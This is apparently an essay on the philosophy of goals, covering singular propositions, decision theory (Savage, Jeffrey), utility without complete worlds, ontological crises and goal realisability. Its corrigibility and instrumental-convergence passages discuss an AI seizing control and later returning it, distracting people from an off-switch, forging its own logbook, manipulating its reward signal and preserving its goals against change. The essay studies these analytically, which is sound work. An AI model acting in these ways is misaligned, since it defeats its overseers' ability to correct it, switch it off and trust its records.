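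Parents' goals can change from general to singular while the wording stays the same. Before conception, a couple who hope for a healthy child have a general goal, which any healthy child of theirs would meet. After the birth, they want *this* child to be healthy. If a nurse exchanged the baby for a healthier one, they would not regard their goal as better achieved.

Past individuals raise fewer problems than future ones. The musician who practises for a demolished concert hall has a goal about a particular building, and that building helped to form the goal. Adams thinks that singular propositions about past things probably still exist, because what exists now can depend on what came before. Many philosophers hold that a singular proposition literally contains the individual it is about. Propositions about Abraham Lincoln are a problem for this view, because he no longer exists and so cannot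 be contained in anything. Merricks, in an essay also called *Singular Propositions*, uses Lincoln in the first of five arguments against the view. If Merricks is right, the absence of Newman 1 does not by itself rule out a singular proposition about the child. Donnellan's objection would remain, because it concerns how our thoughts could be about the child, not what propositions are made of.

### If nothing about tomorrow is true yet

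Aristotle asked whether it is already true or false today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Some philosophers who believe in an open future answer that it is neither. If they are right, "there will be tea at four" is not yet true or false at half past three. The robot might then seem to have nothing definite to aim at.

But the robot can have this goal even if the statement has no truth value at half past three. The goal only requires a condition that sorts histories into successes and failures. "Tea at four" does that however open the future is, because every complete history either has tea at four or doesn't. Similarly, a bookmaker can take a bet on a horse race in the morning and settle it in the afternoon, even if the result was metaphysically open when the bet was placed.

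Adams suggests, though he does not commit himself to the idea, that a prediction might come to be related to a later event that verifies it, without having been true all along. Some relations do hold between things at different times, as when a brush fire in September causes a mudslide in January. We could likewise say that a goal held at half past three comes to be related to a pot of tea at four, once the tea exists.

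A settled future would not make the goal pointless either. If it is already true that there will be tea at four, it may be true because the robot is going to boil the water. So general goals make sense whether the future is open or settled. So does the goal that Paul come to tea tomorrow, because Paul already exists.

If Adams is right, goals about particular unborn individuals lack content, since there is not yet any singular proposition to serve as that content. Denying that the future is open would help only a little, because even if all the facts about the twenty-second century are settled, Newman 1 has had no influence on anyone's thoughts today. The agent can still keep the general goal, though, and that goal supports every plan that anyone could now make for Newman 1.

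### Acts that nobody could perform

Decision theorists turn the descriptive view into mathematics. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described a decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A *state* is a way the world might be for all the agent knows, such as one in which the kettle works. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Putting the kettle on gives hot tea at four if the kettle works and no tea if it doesn't. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, the agent behaves as if it assigned a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, and preferred the act with the highest expected utility.

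An act is therefore a table of possible futures, most of which will never happen. With two states and the four tea outcomes used earlier (hot at four, hot at a quarter past, tepid, none), there are 4², or 16, such tables. The robot can perhaps carry out three of them. Savage's theorem requires preferences over many more, including *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state. It requires these because Savage defines preferring one outcome to another as preferring the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second.

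Some constant acts, meaning acts that give the same outcome in every state, pose no problem. Using the hot tap, for example, gives a tepid cup whether or not the kettle works. But an outcome is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, and the owner may care how the tea was made. If one outcome is "hot tea at four, from our own working kettle", its constant act must deliver tea from a working kettle even in the state where the kettle is broken, and no history fits that description.

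In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome calls the demand behind this, that any outcome can go with any state, the *rectangular field assumption*. A defender of Savage can reply that people often have preferences about things that could never happen, such as preferring to have met Socrates rather than Napoleon. This reply is fair for acts that would merely take a miracle, such as getting hot tea at four from a cold tap. It is much less convincing for a contradiction, because it describes no outcome that anyone could imagine getting.

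Broome has another example in which each prospect is possible but a choice between them is not. Maurice would choose visiting Rome over mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks that staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences seem to go in a circle. Maurice replies that staying at home after turning down Rome differs from staying at home after turning down mountaineering. If so, he has a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

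That ranking is consistent only if Maurice prefers staying at home having refused Rome to staying at home having refused the mountains. Nobody can offer him this choice, because what he refuses depends on what he was offered. Broome calls such preferences *non-practical*. They are a problem for anyone who identifies preferences with patterns of choice, since no choice could reveal them. On the descriptive view, Maurice can compare the two descriptions and find one worse without having to choose between them. But unless there is some limit on which differences may reasonably matter, he could defend almost any circle of choices by distinguishing outcomes finely enough. Broome argues that reason sets such limits.

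### Giving values to propositions

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), did without the separate lists of acts, states and outcomes. In his theory they are all propositions, and an agent has a probability and a *desirability* for each. "The robot puts the kettle on" is a proposition, and so are "the kettle works" and "there is tea at four". If *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are mutually exclusive and cover every way in which *X* could be true, then

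des(*X*) = P(*Y*₁ | *X*) × des(*X* and *Y*₁) + P(*Y*₂ | *X*) × des(*X* and *Y*₂) + …

where P(*Y*₁ | *X*) is the probability of *Y*₁ given *X*. The desirability of a proposition is thus the average desirability of the ways in which it might be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to hot tea at four, 0.2 to hot tea at a quarter past, and 0.2 to no tea at all, with desirabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. Given the proposition that there will be hot tea by a quarter past, the tea arrives at four with probability 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 and at a quarter past with probability 0.25. The desirability of the proposition is therefore 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. Before the robot learns anything, its prospects are worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72. So it would be good news for the robot to learn that tea is coming by a quarter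 past, even if it didn't learn exactly when.

This calculation doesn't require a description of a complete future, and more detail can be added later. Perhaps the tea at four will be in the blue pot, with probability two thirds and desirability 1.1, or in the chipped brown one, with probability one third and desirability 0.8. The weighted average is still 1, so the earlier figures don't change. Jeffrey also doesn't need constant acts. He leaves contradictions out of the ranking, so the agent never has to assign a value to tea from a kettle that both works and is broken. And since both of Maurice's ways of staying at home are ordinary propositions, each can have a desirability even though he can never choose between them.

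Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, which is a problem because an act can be good news without doing any good. Suppose a healthy mains voltage makes the kettle more likely to work and also makes the robot more likely to polish the spoons. "The robot polishes the spoons" is then good news about the tea, and a robot that chose its acts by their news value might start polishing even though this doesn't help make tea. Defenders of Jeffrey answer that a robot that already knows the voltage learns nothing more about the kettle from its own polishing. Other decision theorists prefer a formula that counts only what an act would cause. That seems a better starting point for a theory of goals, since having a goal involves acting to bring something about and not only being glad to hear of it.

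Savage's imaginary acts also allow his axioms to fix a single set of probabilities for the agent. In Jeffrey's theory, different combinations of probabilities and desirabilities can usually produce the same ranking of propositions, so even with a complete record of the robot's preferences, we might not be able to tell how likely it thought the kettle was to work.

### Utility without complete worlds

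Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's theory, with the axioms of the mathematician Ethan Bolker, to argue against a view of goals that he suspects many AI researchers share. He calls this view *reductive utility*. It treats each complete physical description of the universe, down to the last particle, as a possible world. On this view, a rational agent has a utility function that gives each world a number, and a computer program could calculate that number from the world's description to any desired accuracy.

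On this account, a robot that wants tea would need a function that can find the tea among the particles, and an agent that cares about beauty would need a beauty detector that works on quarks. Demski's alternative starts with the agent and the things it can think about. Tables, chairs and quarks have the same status because the agent infers all of them from experience. Complete worlds need not exist, since it may always be possible to add detail to a description, such as the colour of the teapot.

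His main example is a button. An agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does, and it may wait as long as it likes. A program that tried to calculate the utility of a whole history would look through the days for a press. If there was one, the program would find it and return 10. If there was none, it would search forever without returning anything, so this utility function is not computable. Someone who holds the reductive picture must then deny that the agent can have this goal, which is easy enough to state in a sentence. (Goals that depend on an infinite history bring other troubles too.)

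Demski replies that the agent needs only a current probability that it will press the button and a way of updating it, so it never has to evaluate a whole history. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 that it will never press. It divides the other 3/4 among the days, giving half of that to the first day, a quarter to the second, and so on. At the start, its expected utility is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 3/5 and the expected utility to 2. After two days, they fall to 3/7 and about −1.4. The agent can calculate all of these values easily. Pressing now is worth 10, so, as Demski remarks, an agent like this would press the button at once.

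The sums are easy partly because the probabilities are easy to compute. One reviewer of the essay proposed a version in which someone picks a computer program at random on the first day, and the button goes down on day *n* if the program stops after exactly *n* steps. This is easy to simulate day by day, but the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program ever stops, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. So giving values directly to propositions does not guarantee that an agent can compute those values. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and added that Jeffrey's framework does not supply the language in which an agent frames its propositions. This omission matters most when a new world model no longer contains the old terms.

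Demski later conceded that he had run together several separate points and illustrated them with a false dichotomy. For example, an agent could have a utility function over complete worlds that is not computable. But the reviewer's objections don't refute his more modest claim that an agent can have a definite goal without having a number for every complete world. He also finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even roughly, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. This seems plausible, since a person can want tea without holding a view on the position of every particle in the teapot.

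### How things end and how they get there

"Tea at four" describes only the end of a history, while the order not to wake the baby covers all of it. Utility functions can differ in the same way. In the toy kitchen, a utility function over final states needs eight numbers. A utility function over histories could in principle need 8³¹, though a short description is often enough.

Steven Byrnes applies the distinction to AI in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). He starts with a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. If the customer cares only about which pizza he ends up with, he is wasting his money. But if he doesn't care about pizza and just enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, his behaviour is sensible, because he is buying cheap entertainment.

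The example shows how little preferences over histories constrain behaviour. Byrnes cites an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function over whole histories, such as one that gives 1 to the history that actually results and 0 to all the others. An observer must therefore assume something about what an agent's preferences cover before concluding that the agent is working against them. If goals may describe histories in any way, every agent's behaviour fits more than one goal, as Scheffler says of the cat's crouching.

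Byrnes is interested in histories because of *corrigibility*. In his sense, an AI system is corrigible if it lets people switch it off or change its goals, repairs the off-switch if it breaks, and does not try to get anyone to press the switch or refrain from pressing it. He doubts that a goal only about the distant future could produce all of this behaviour. For example, if the goal is for humans to end up in control, an AI could achieve it by taking control now, keeping it for a century, and then handing it back. But people want humans to *remain* in control, including during that century.

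As a remedy, Byrnes sketches an AI that gives each plan two scores, one for how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and one for how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. The AI then picks a plan that does well on both. Byrnes argues that such an AI would not deliberately rewrite itself to escape human control, because a plan to do so would score very low on control. He accepts that it might still do so by accident, and that it would make fewer paperclips than an AI that scored plans only on paperclips.

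Final states and histories are harder to separate than the example suggests, because final states contain records. If a logbook lists everything that happened, a goal about the whole history can be restated as a goal about what the logbook contains at the end. But the two goals coincide only where forgery is impossible, because only the goal about the logbook gives an agent a reason to forge it.

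A commenter on Byrnes's post raised the more serious objection that even a description of the whole history leaves something out. Whether an AI can be switched off depends on what *would* happen if someone tried. A history in which nobody ever touches the switch might contain an AI that would have shut down at once, or one that had quietly made sure nobody would want to press it. An AI whose goal is only that the switch never gets pressed without a shutdown can meet that goal by distracting everyone from the switch. To exclude this, the goal has to cover what the AI would have done in histories that never happen. Byrnes replied that, with a sufficiently detailed scoring system, histories that contain manipulation could be given lower scores, and the scoring could even take account of what the AI was trying to do. This relies heavily on the AI's own concepts of manipulation and control, and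 Byrnes regards it as an open question what happens when the AI meets a situation in which those concepts break down.

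## The view that a goal changes meaning as the agent learns

An AI with the goal of keeping people in control may learn of situations that its concept of control doesn't fit. Its description of the goal may then stop distinguishing success from failure, or may draw the line between them in a different place. On the last of the three views, goals are always open to this kind of change, because a goal is a sign and what a sign means depends on what else the agent knows.

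Villarreal developed this view in three forum posts, largely as an attack on the orthogonality thesis. In the theory of signs, a sign joins a *signifier*, such as the word "apple", to what it stands for. A *first-order sign* stands for something directly, as "apple" does. A *higher-order sign* stands for other signs. A child hearing "apple juice" for the first time works out its meaning from what she knows about apples and juice, so for her it is a higher-order sign. Later she may know it simply as the name of the drink in the carton, and would still understand it even if "apple" came to mean pine cones. The phrase has then become a first-order sign, a change Villarreal calls *sign function collapse*.

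His argument has roughly five steps.

1. A goal is a sign. It represents the last step of the agent's plan, and the agent stores it in some physical form, such as ones and zeros in a computer's memory.
2. Signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs. A goal that the agent could not tell from the alternatives would give it no reason to act.
3. An agent can represent something new, which does not yet exist, only through other signs.
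4. When the agent learns something that it can use in its plans, the relations between its signs change, and so does the meaning of its goal.
5. Goals therefore cannot vary freely with intelligence, because a more intelligent agent knows more and so has a different and more complex goal.

Villarreal's example for the third step is the search for a theory of quantum gravity. Physicists use the phrase to mean whatever theory will fill a certain gap in physics, and they can describe that gap only through the theories around it. He contrasts this with the answer to a sum. We can think of 4 as the result of applying a rule to 2 and 2, or just as the name of a number, so the sign can collapse. "A theory of quantum gravity" has nothing to collapse into until someone finds the theory.

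This describes well what the first aeroplane builders had in mind, but it covers fewer goals than it might seem to. The cup of tea to be made by four does not exist at half past three either, but the robot already knows what tea is, just as the thermostat set to 31 degrees already has the right scale.

### What the commenters replied

Readers of the first post objected to several of these steps. One said that a goal need not single out one best state of the world, and that the states an agent aims for need to differ only from *some* of the others. Villarreal answered that he meant states as the agent represents them, however simplified, and that each state the agent considers as a possible goal must still differ from the rest.

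The answer defends the second step but leaves the fourth open to objection. In the toy kitchen with three variables, four of the eight possible final states satisfy "tea at four". If the robot learns to notice a fourth variable, whether the teapot is blue, there are sixteen possible states and eight of them satisfy the goal. There are now many more relations between states, but success still depends only on whether there is tea. The same commenter suspected that much of the disagreement came from this point, since new knowledge might change how the goal is related to other signs without changing what it means.

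The commenter also denied that signs have a fixed order. Mathematicians can treat a real number as a basic object or define it through relations among fractions, and both methods give the same numbers. Villarreal replied that in such cases one signifier belongs to two different signs, and a person can know one without knowing the other. This seems right, since the child may know the drink in the carton but not know that it comes from apples.

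But two people can therefore want the same carton through different signs. Their goals differ in practice only when a shop sells a carton of pear juice labelled "apple juice". That carton will satisfy someone who wants whatever drink is called "apple juice", but not someone who wants juice made from apples. So the order of a sign can affect what counts as success, although it makes no difference in most shops.

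Villarreal uses a more serious example of the same kind to explain *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A simple thermostat for an air conditioner contains a metal strip that bends in the heat and completes a circuit. Suppose an agent wants the strip bent and the cooling on. If the agent still treats the bent strip as a sign of temperature, it will put a heater near the thermostat. If it no longer treats the strip as a sign of temperature, its goal is only a bent strip and a running air conditioner, so it can screw the strip into position and attach it to a unit that is already on.

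The two goals are different, although the same words describe both. Villarreal thinks that any agent with a consistent utility function will end up with the second one, because ranking states of the world turns each combination of signs into a single item on a list. That does not follow if utility functions can cover histories. Such a function can give a high number to a history in which heat bends the strip and a low number to one in which a screw bends it, much as Searle's account lets an intention include how its object comes about.

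Another commenter suggested describing the agent from outside. Both before and after the robot learns about tannin, its owner can say that it wants to make tea. The commenter said that a more intelligent agent may have a richer idea of its goal without having a different goal. Because any behaviour fits many goals, the commenter admitted, an observer who describes agents this way needs assumptions about what they are like, but the commenter still thought the approach worthwhile. For questions of safety, people care about the goal as they would describe it, not about how complicated it is inside the machine.

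Villarreal answered that the human description is itself a sign, and expresses the goal only at one moment and with our present associations. That may be so, but anyone who says that a goal has *changed* must keep some description fixed to compare the goal before and after. If every new association produced a new goal, the robot would have a new goal each time it checked the time, and no two people could want the same thing.

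### How much of the argument is left

The first step holds for any agent that represents its goal, and the third holds for goals that involve something of a new kind. The second holds if it means that a goal must exclude something. It does not hold in the stronger form that the fourth step requires, in which a sign's meaning includes every relation it has to every other sign.

One can test whether a goal has changed by looking for a history that counted as a success before the agent learned something and counts as a failure afterwards. Learning about tannin produces no such history, but learning at ten to four that the owner uses "tea" to mean camomile does, because a pot of black tea no longer counts as a success. Even then, the goal may not have changed. If the robot was aiming at whatever the owner meant by "tea", it had the same goal throughout and learned that it was wrong about what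 would meet it. If it was aiming at black tea, it has taken up a new goal.

The physicists are in the same position. Suppose one of them learns of a new effect and decides that a theory of quantum gravity must explain it. If she always wanted a theory that fits the facts about gravity, whatever they turned out to be, her goal is the same and she has learned more about what it requires. If her goal was to explain five particular things, adding a sixth gives her a different goal. The phrase "a theory of quantum gravity" fits either goal, and she may never have had to decide which she meant.

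The fifth step keeps only a modest truth. An agent must be able to represent a goal in order to have it, and Bostrom already accepted that some goals may be too complex for an agent with very little memory. Nothing in the argument shows that a highly intelligent agent cannot have a simple goal, since it could know everything there is to know about paperclips and use it all to make more of them. When a commenter asked in which direction greater intelligence would push goals, for instance towards less kindness, Villarreal said that he could not name one. He expects agents of similar intelligence in similar surroundings to have similar goals, which gives the surroundings a good share of the work. (Critics of the orthogonality thesis have other arguments that do not depend on signs.)

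He also uses a thought experiment to argue that an agent with fixed goals would be less capable. An inventor builds a clockwork woman with a plan for every situation he can foresee, and a goddess makes a living copy of her, Galatea. When Galatea comes into conflict with the automaton, she can set out to invent a device to stop it without yet knowing what the device will be. The automaton cannot invent anything in a situation its plans do not cover, because its goals are all particular states of the world that it already knows how to represent.

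The story conflates having a fixed final goal with being unable to form open subgoals. One commenter pointed out that exploration, like filling the kettle, can be a means instead of a final goal. An automaton with a fixed final goal could still adopt the subgoal of finding *something* that would stop Galatea, and this subgoal would be just as open as hers. Villarreal's automaton loses because he stipulates that it cannot form such subgoals, and its fixed final goal contributes little to the loss.

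### When the old terms disappear

One version of the worry needs no theory of signs. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose utility function applies to the states or objects in its world model, and that then replaces this model with a better one. If the new model does not contain the old states or objects, the agent is in an *ontological crisis*. It has a goal, but it cannot tell how well any future described in its new terms would meet it, so it cannot plan.

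His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a model based on quantum physics. In that model, atoms are not clearly defined and may not appear at all. The old utility function still needs a value for their movement, which the new model may not provide.

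A designer could avoid the crisis by never letting the agent change its model, but such an agent would not be very powerful. Or the designer could define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by always trying to maximise the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. The reward signal is only a stand-in for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

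He proposes to translate the utility function instead. Call the old model *O*₀, the new one *O*₁ and the old utility function *U*. The task is to find a map φ that matches each state in the new model with a state in the old one, or with several old states that each have a probability. The agent can then score a new state *s* by averaging the old scores:

*U*₁(*s*) = φ(*r*₁ | *s*) × *U*(*r*₁) + φ(*r*₂ | *s*) × *U*(*r*₂) + …

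where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the states of the old model, and φ(*r*₁ | *s*) is the probability that the map gives to *r*₁ when it starts from *s*.

The difficult part is choosing φ. De Blanc considers only models with a finite number of states, in which an action moves the world from one state to another with some probability and each state produces sensor readings with some probability. He wants the map to depend on how the states are connected, not on what the programmers called them. So he looks for two maps, φ from the new model to the old one and another back, that let each model simulate the other. One can translate a state from the new model into the old one, work out there what an action would do, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should also agree.

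He measures closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. A program adds up the divergences for every action and for the sensor readings, then repeatedly adjusts the two maps slightly to reduce the total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran the program ten times from random starting points, and the first two columns below show the best map it found. The third column gives the translated utility for the agent's goal. The last column applies the same map to a goal he does not discuss, standing in the third of the four cells.

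| New cell | Matching old cell | Goal was the right end | Goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants it, as almost anyone would expect. The sensors help because they distinguish the two ends in both models.

The results are worse for the goal in the last column. In a corridor of four cells, "the third from the left" and "one short of the right end" are the same cell. In a corridor of five they are different cells, and the map gives the second description a full score and the first about half. Whether that is a good translation depends on why somebody wanted the agent there, and the maps contain no information about that. The agent will go to the wrong cell if it was sent to reach a socket in the wall at the third cell from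 the left, but to the correct cell if it was meant to stand next to a door at the right end.

Even this small translation loses information. If the agent steps right from the middle cell, the new model predicts that it will be in cell 4. Going through the old model instead gives probabilities of only about 0.36 for cell 4, about 0.5 for the right end, and about 0.14 for staying in the middle. Some error of this kind is inevitable when five cells are mapped onto four.

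De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to one class of models, it would take too much computation for large ones, and the program sometimes settled on worse maps than the one in the table. The method also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, steps of different lengths, and models with a lot of internal structure, such as any useful model of a kitchen.

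Another problem would remain even with more computing power. Suppose the robot's old model has a single state for "tea ready", and its new model distinguishes tea from hot water coloured brown. If the two behave alike in every way that the old model covers, a map based on structure provides no basis for excluding the coloured water. The owner would exclude it because she knows what she wanted the tea for.

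People go through ontological crises too, and de Blanc suggests finding out how they manage. People who wanted their rooms at 20 degrees did not have to give up that goal when physicists changed their minds about atoms, possibly because they had never defined warmth in terms of atoms. Demski's agent, for which chairs and quarks have the same status, would have a similar advantage, but it would still have a problem if chairs turned out not to exist.

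### Does dropping a goal count as failing it?

De Blanc assumes that the agent will try to carry its old goal over to its new model. It could instead drop the goal and adopt one that is easy to state in that model. Many AI theorists have thought that a rational agent would never do this. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument. An agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will not choose an action that it foresees would alter the function, because afterwards it would no longer maximise the function it cares about now.

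The argument is part of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that certain means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for most goals, so agents with very different final goals will probably pursue them. Preserving one's present goal is usually listed among these means. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that it should not be. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

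In an example from discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She paints on the first day. That evening she can press a button that will preserve her goal, and she knows that if she doesn't, she will wake up without the goal and never finish the wall. She doesn't press it. The next day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants.

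The paper rejects the natural answer that Marian went wrong on the first evening, when she still had the goal and chose not to keep it. It would normally be irrational to make sure today that one will lack the means one needs tomorrow, for instance by pouring away the paint, but the paper makes an exception when the means is the goal itself. In that case the failure comes only after the agent has lost the goal, so it is not a failure to achieve any goal the agent then has.

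A critic replied that this puts the mistake in the wrong place. An agent is means-irrational if she fails to take the necessary means to a goal she has, whether or not she still has that goal when the results arrive. On the first evening Marian wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she presses the button. The satisfaction condition of her goal concerns the wall and does not depend on what she will want on the second day, so if the wall is left unpainted, that goal is not met, even if she has stopped caring about it.

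The woman who left money for a silver cup will have been dead for years, and will have no goals, when her trustees deliver the cup to Newman 1. If she burned her will on her last evening while still wanting the child to have the cup, she would plainly be defeating her own purpose, even though the failure would come after her death. Southan and colleagues can agree that this would be irrational, because a will is an ordinary means to an end. But the reason for excusing Marian was that her failure comes after her goal has gone, and this is equally true of the woman who burns her will.

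Other critics describe the disagreement as one about how an agent scores the future. Suppose that at half past three the robot can keep the goal of tea at four, which it has a 0.9 chance of achieving, or exchange it for the goal that the kitchen have a floor at four, which is practically certain. If the robot scores both options by its current goal, keeping that goal is worth 0.9 and exchanging it is worth 0, because nobody else will make tea. If it scores each option by the goal it would have at four, keeping is still worth 0.9 but exchanging is worth 1. An agent that used the second method would exchange its goals for easy ones whenever it could, and it would be strange to say that it had ever wanted tea.

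The paper replies that it assumes neither method. It does not predict that agents will abandon their goals or claim that they gain by doing so, and it accepts that keeping a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it. It claims only that means-rationality does not forbid giving a goal up. According to the paper, an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant in any future in which it no longer has that goal.

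Such an agent seems to have a slightly different goal, which is tea at four *if it still wants tea*. Many human goals have this condition. Someone who books a restaurant for Friday usually wants the dinner only if she still feels like it on Friday, and if she loses interest on Thursday, nothing has gone wrong. The paper's conclusion is correct about goals like hers. But the plain goal of tea at four picks out a different set of histories, which excludes any history in which the robot loses interest and there is no tea at four.

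Dropping even a plain goal is not always a failure. Suppose the neighbour has promised to bring a pot of tea if the robot stops wanting to make any. By the standard of its own goal, the robot should then stop wanting to. An agent may also have several goals that compete. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which cites Southan's paper among the criticisms of instrumental convergence, argues that even if staying in operation helps with one goal, we can't conclude that it helps with all of an agent's goals taken together unless we know what the others are and how much each one matters. The same applies to preserving a goal. A smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants to live to ninety has good reason to get rid of the first desire.

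A mistake about means is also different from a lack of good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates what it would be coherent for a person to intend from what they ought to intend, and notes that theories disagree about whether a madman ought to intend the means to his mad ends. If Marian wanted to paint over her neighbour's windows, leaving the button alone might be incoherent and still be the best thing she could do.

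How much an agent loses by dropping a goal depends on how much the agent still has to do to achieve it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that an analysis by Gallow, another critic of instrumental convergence, still finds some bias towards preserving one's desires. The paper's own argument, which concerns shutdown, does not rely on any such general tendency. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating for a certain time, stopping the agent early makes success less likely. Marian's wall needs a second day of painting, so losing the goal overnight would leave it unfinished, just as losing the paint would. But if the robot has already set an automatic kettle that will make the tea without further help, the tea will be ready at four even if the robot drops the goal.

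An agent that expects its world model to change therefore has some reason to protect its goal in advance, but it is not always clear which meaning of the goal it should protect. The agent in the corridor could have written itself a note before it counted the cells. If its goal was the third cell, it could have written "third from the left" or "one short of the right end", which described the same cell as long as it believed there were four. Unless something in its design or history favoured one description, its original goal did not determine which to preserve.

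## Which goals an agent can guarantee with the information it has

An agent may know exactly what its goal means and still be unable to guarantee that goal. The goals it can guarantee depend on what it can find out in time and what it can change.

Letier and van Lamsweerde define realisability in terms of the variables that an agent monitors and controls, and illustrate this with a mine pump. A high-water sensor monitors the water level and controls a signal. The pump controller, a separate agent, monitors that signal and a similar low-water signal, and controls the pump's switch. It does not monitor the water itself or the sky above the mine, and it does not control the motor.

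A *transition system* describes how an agent may behave. It consists of the values that the agent's controlled variables may have at the start, and a rule for every later moment. The rule determines which values the agent may choose next, sometimes several, based on everything it has monitored and controlled so far. Together with everything the rest of the world might do, the transition system produces a set of histories. Letier and van Lamsweerde call a goal realisable by an agent if some transition system for that agent produces exactly the histories that the goal allows.

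Suppose the goal is that whenever the high-water signal is on, the switch is on at the next moment. The controller can realise this with a rule that permits only "on" after a high-water signal and either position at other times. But if the goal is that whenever the *water* is high, the *motor* is on at the next moment, no rule will match it, because the controller doesn't monitor the water or control the motor.

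### Five causes

Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealisable by an agent exactly when at least one of five conditions holds. Each condition suggests its own repairs.

A goal lacks *monitorability* when it refers to something the agent cannot monitor. For example, an autopilot should enable reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, when the plane is moving on the runway, but it cannot directly monitor whether the plane is doing so. The designers therefore assume that the plane is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning, and they add a sensor that sends pulses exactly when the wheels turn. The autopilot's new goal is to enable reverse thrust when it receives pulses, which it can realise. As Letier and van Lamsweerde point out, the assumption about the wheels is too strong, because a plane can aquaplane on a wet runway, moving without its wheels turning.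 The autopilot might then meet its new goal while the plane keeps moving without reverse thrust.

The corresponding problem with actions is lack of *controllability*, which means the agent cannot directly control what the goal concerns. For example, the goal may concern the motor when the controller can only operate the switch. A designer can split such a goal into one that requires the controller to turn the switch on and another that requires the motor to run when the switch is on.

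*External unachievability*, the problem with the broken kettle, can also affect an agent that monitors and controls everything its goal mentions. Suppose a controller must turn a pump on after a high-water signal and off after a low-water signal. If a faulty sensor causes both signals to come on at once, the controller cannot meet both requirements.

Letier and van Lamsweerde give an example from the London ambulance service. Within three minutes of an urgent call, the service should send an ambulance that can reach the scene in eleven minutes. It cannot do this when every nearby ambulance is busy. The designers can exempt such cases, which makes the goal easier to meet but does not help the patient. They can instead add the goal that every location always has a free ambulance within eleven minutes of it, but someone must then realise that goal too.

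The remaining causes are *reference to the future* and *unbounded achievement*. In unbounded achievement, the goal has no deadline, so an agent can put it off forever without clearly failing at any point.

### Choices that depend on the future

Reference to the future rules out very few goals in this subject. For example, a controller can realise the goal "If the high-water signal comes on, the switch must be on within five minutes", because it already has the signal when it acts and it controls the switch. Such a reference is a problem only when a goal makes a present choice depend on a later fact that the agent does not control.

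Suppose the mine's owner orders the controller to run the pump at noon only if the water will be high at one o'clock. On Monday and Tuesday, the controller receives exactly the same signals up to noon. On Monday, a storm breaks at a quarter past twelve and the water is high at one. On Tuesday, the sky stays clear and the water stays low. The order therefore allows the pump to run at noon on Monday but not on Tuesday. The controller's rule depends only on what has happened so far, so it must permit the same switch positions at noon on both days. No rule matches the order exactly, because permitting "on" allows a mistake on Tuesday, while permitting only "off" excludes something the order allows on Monday.

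More intelligence would not help a controller with these records. It could predict the storm from falling air pressure only if it had a barometer, and then its records for the two mornings would differ. In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) describes a device that must grant access exactly when somebody is about to request it, and says that this "requires clairvoyance".

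One repair is to have the controller monitor a forecast signal. Its new goal is to run the pump only if the latest forecast was "high". The designer also assumes that whenever the forecast is "high", the water will be high in an hour. The new goal and this assumption together imply the original order. Specifications like this have the general form "E implies M", where E is what the designer assumes about the environment and M is what the system must do if E holds. Lamport describes this form in a note on Lamport and Abadi (1993), *Composing Specifications*.

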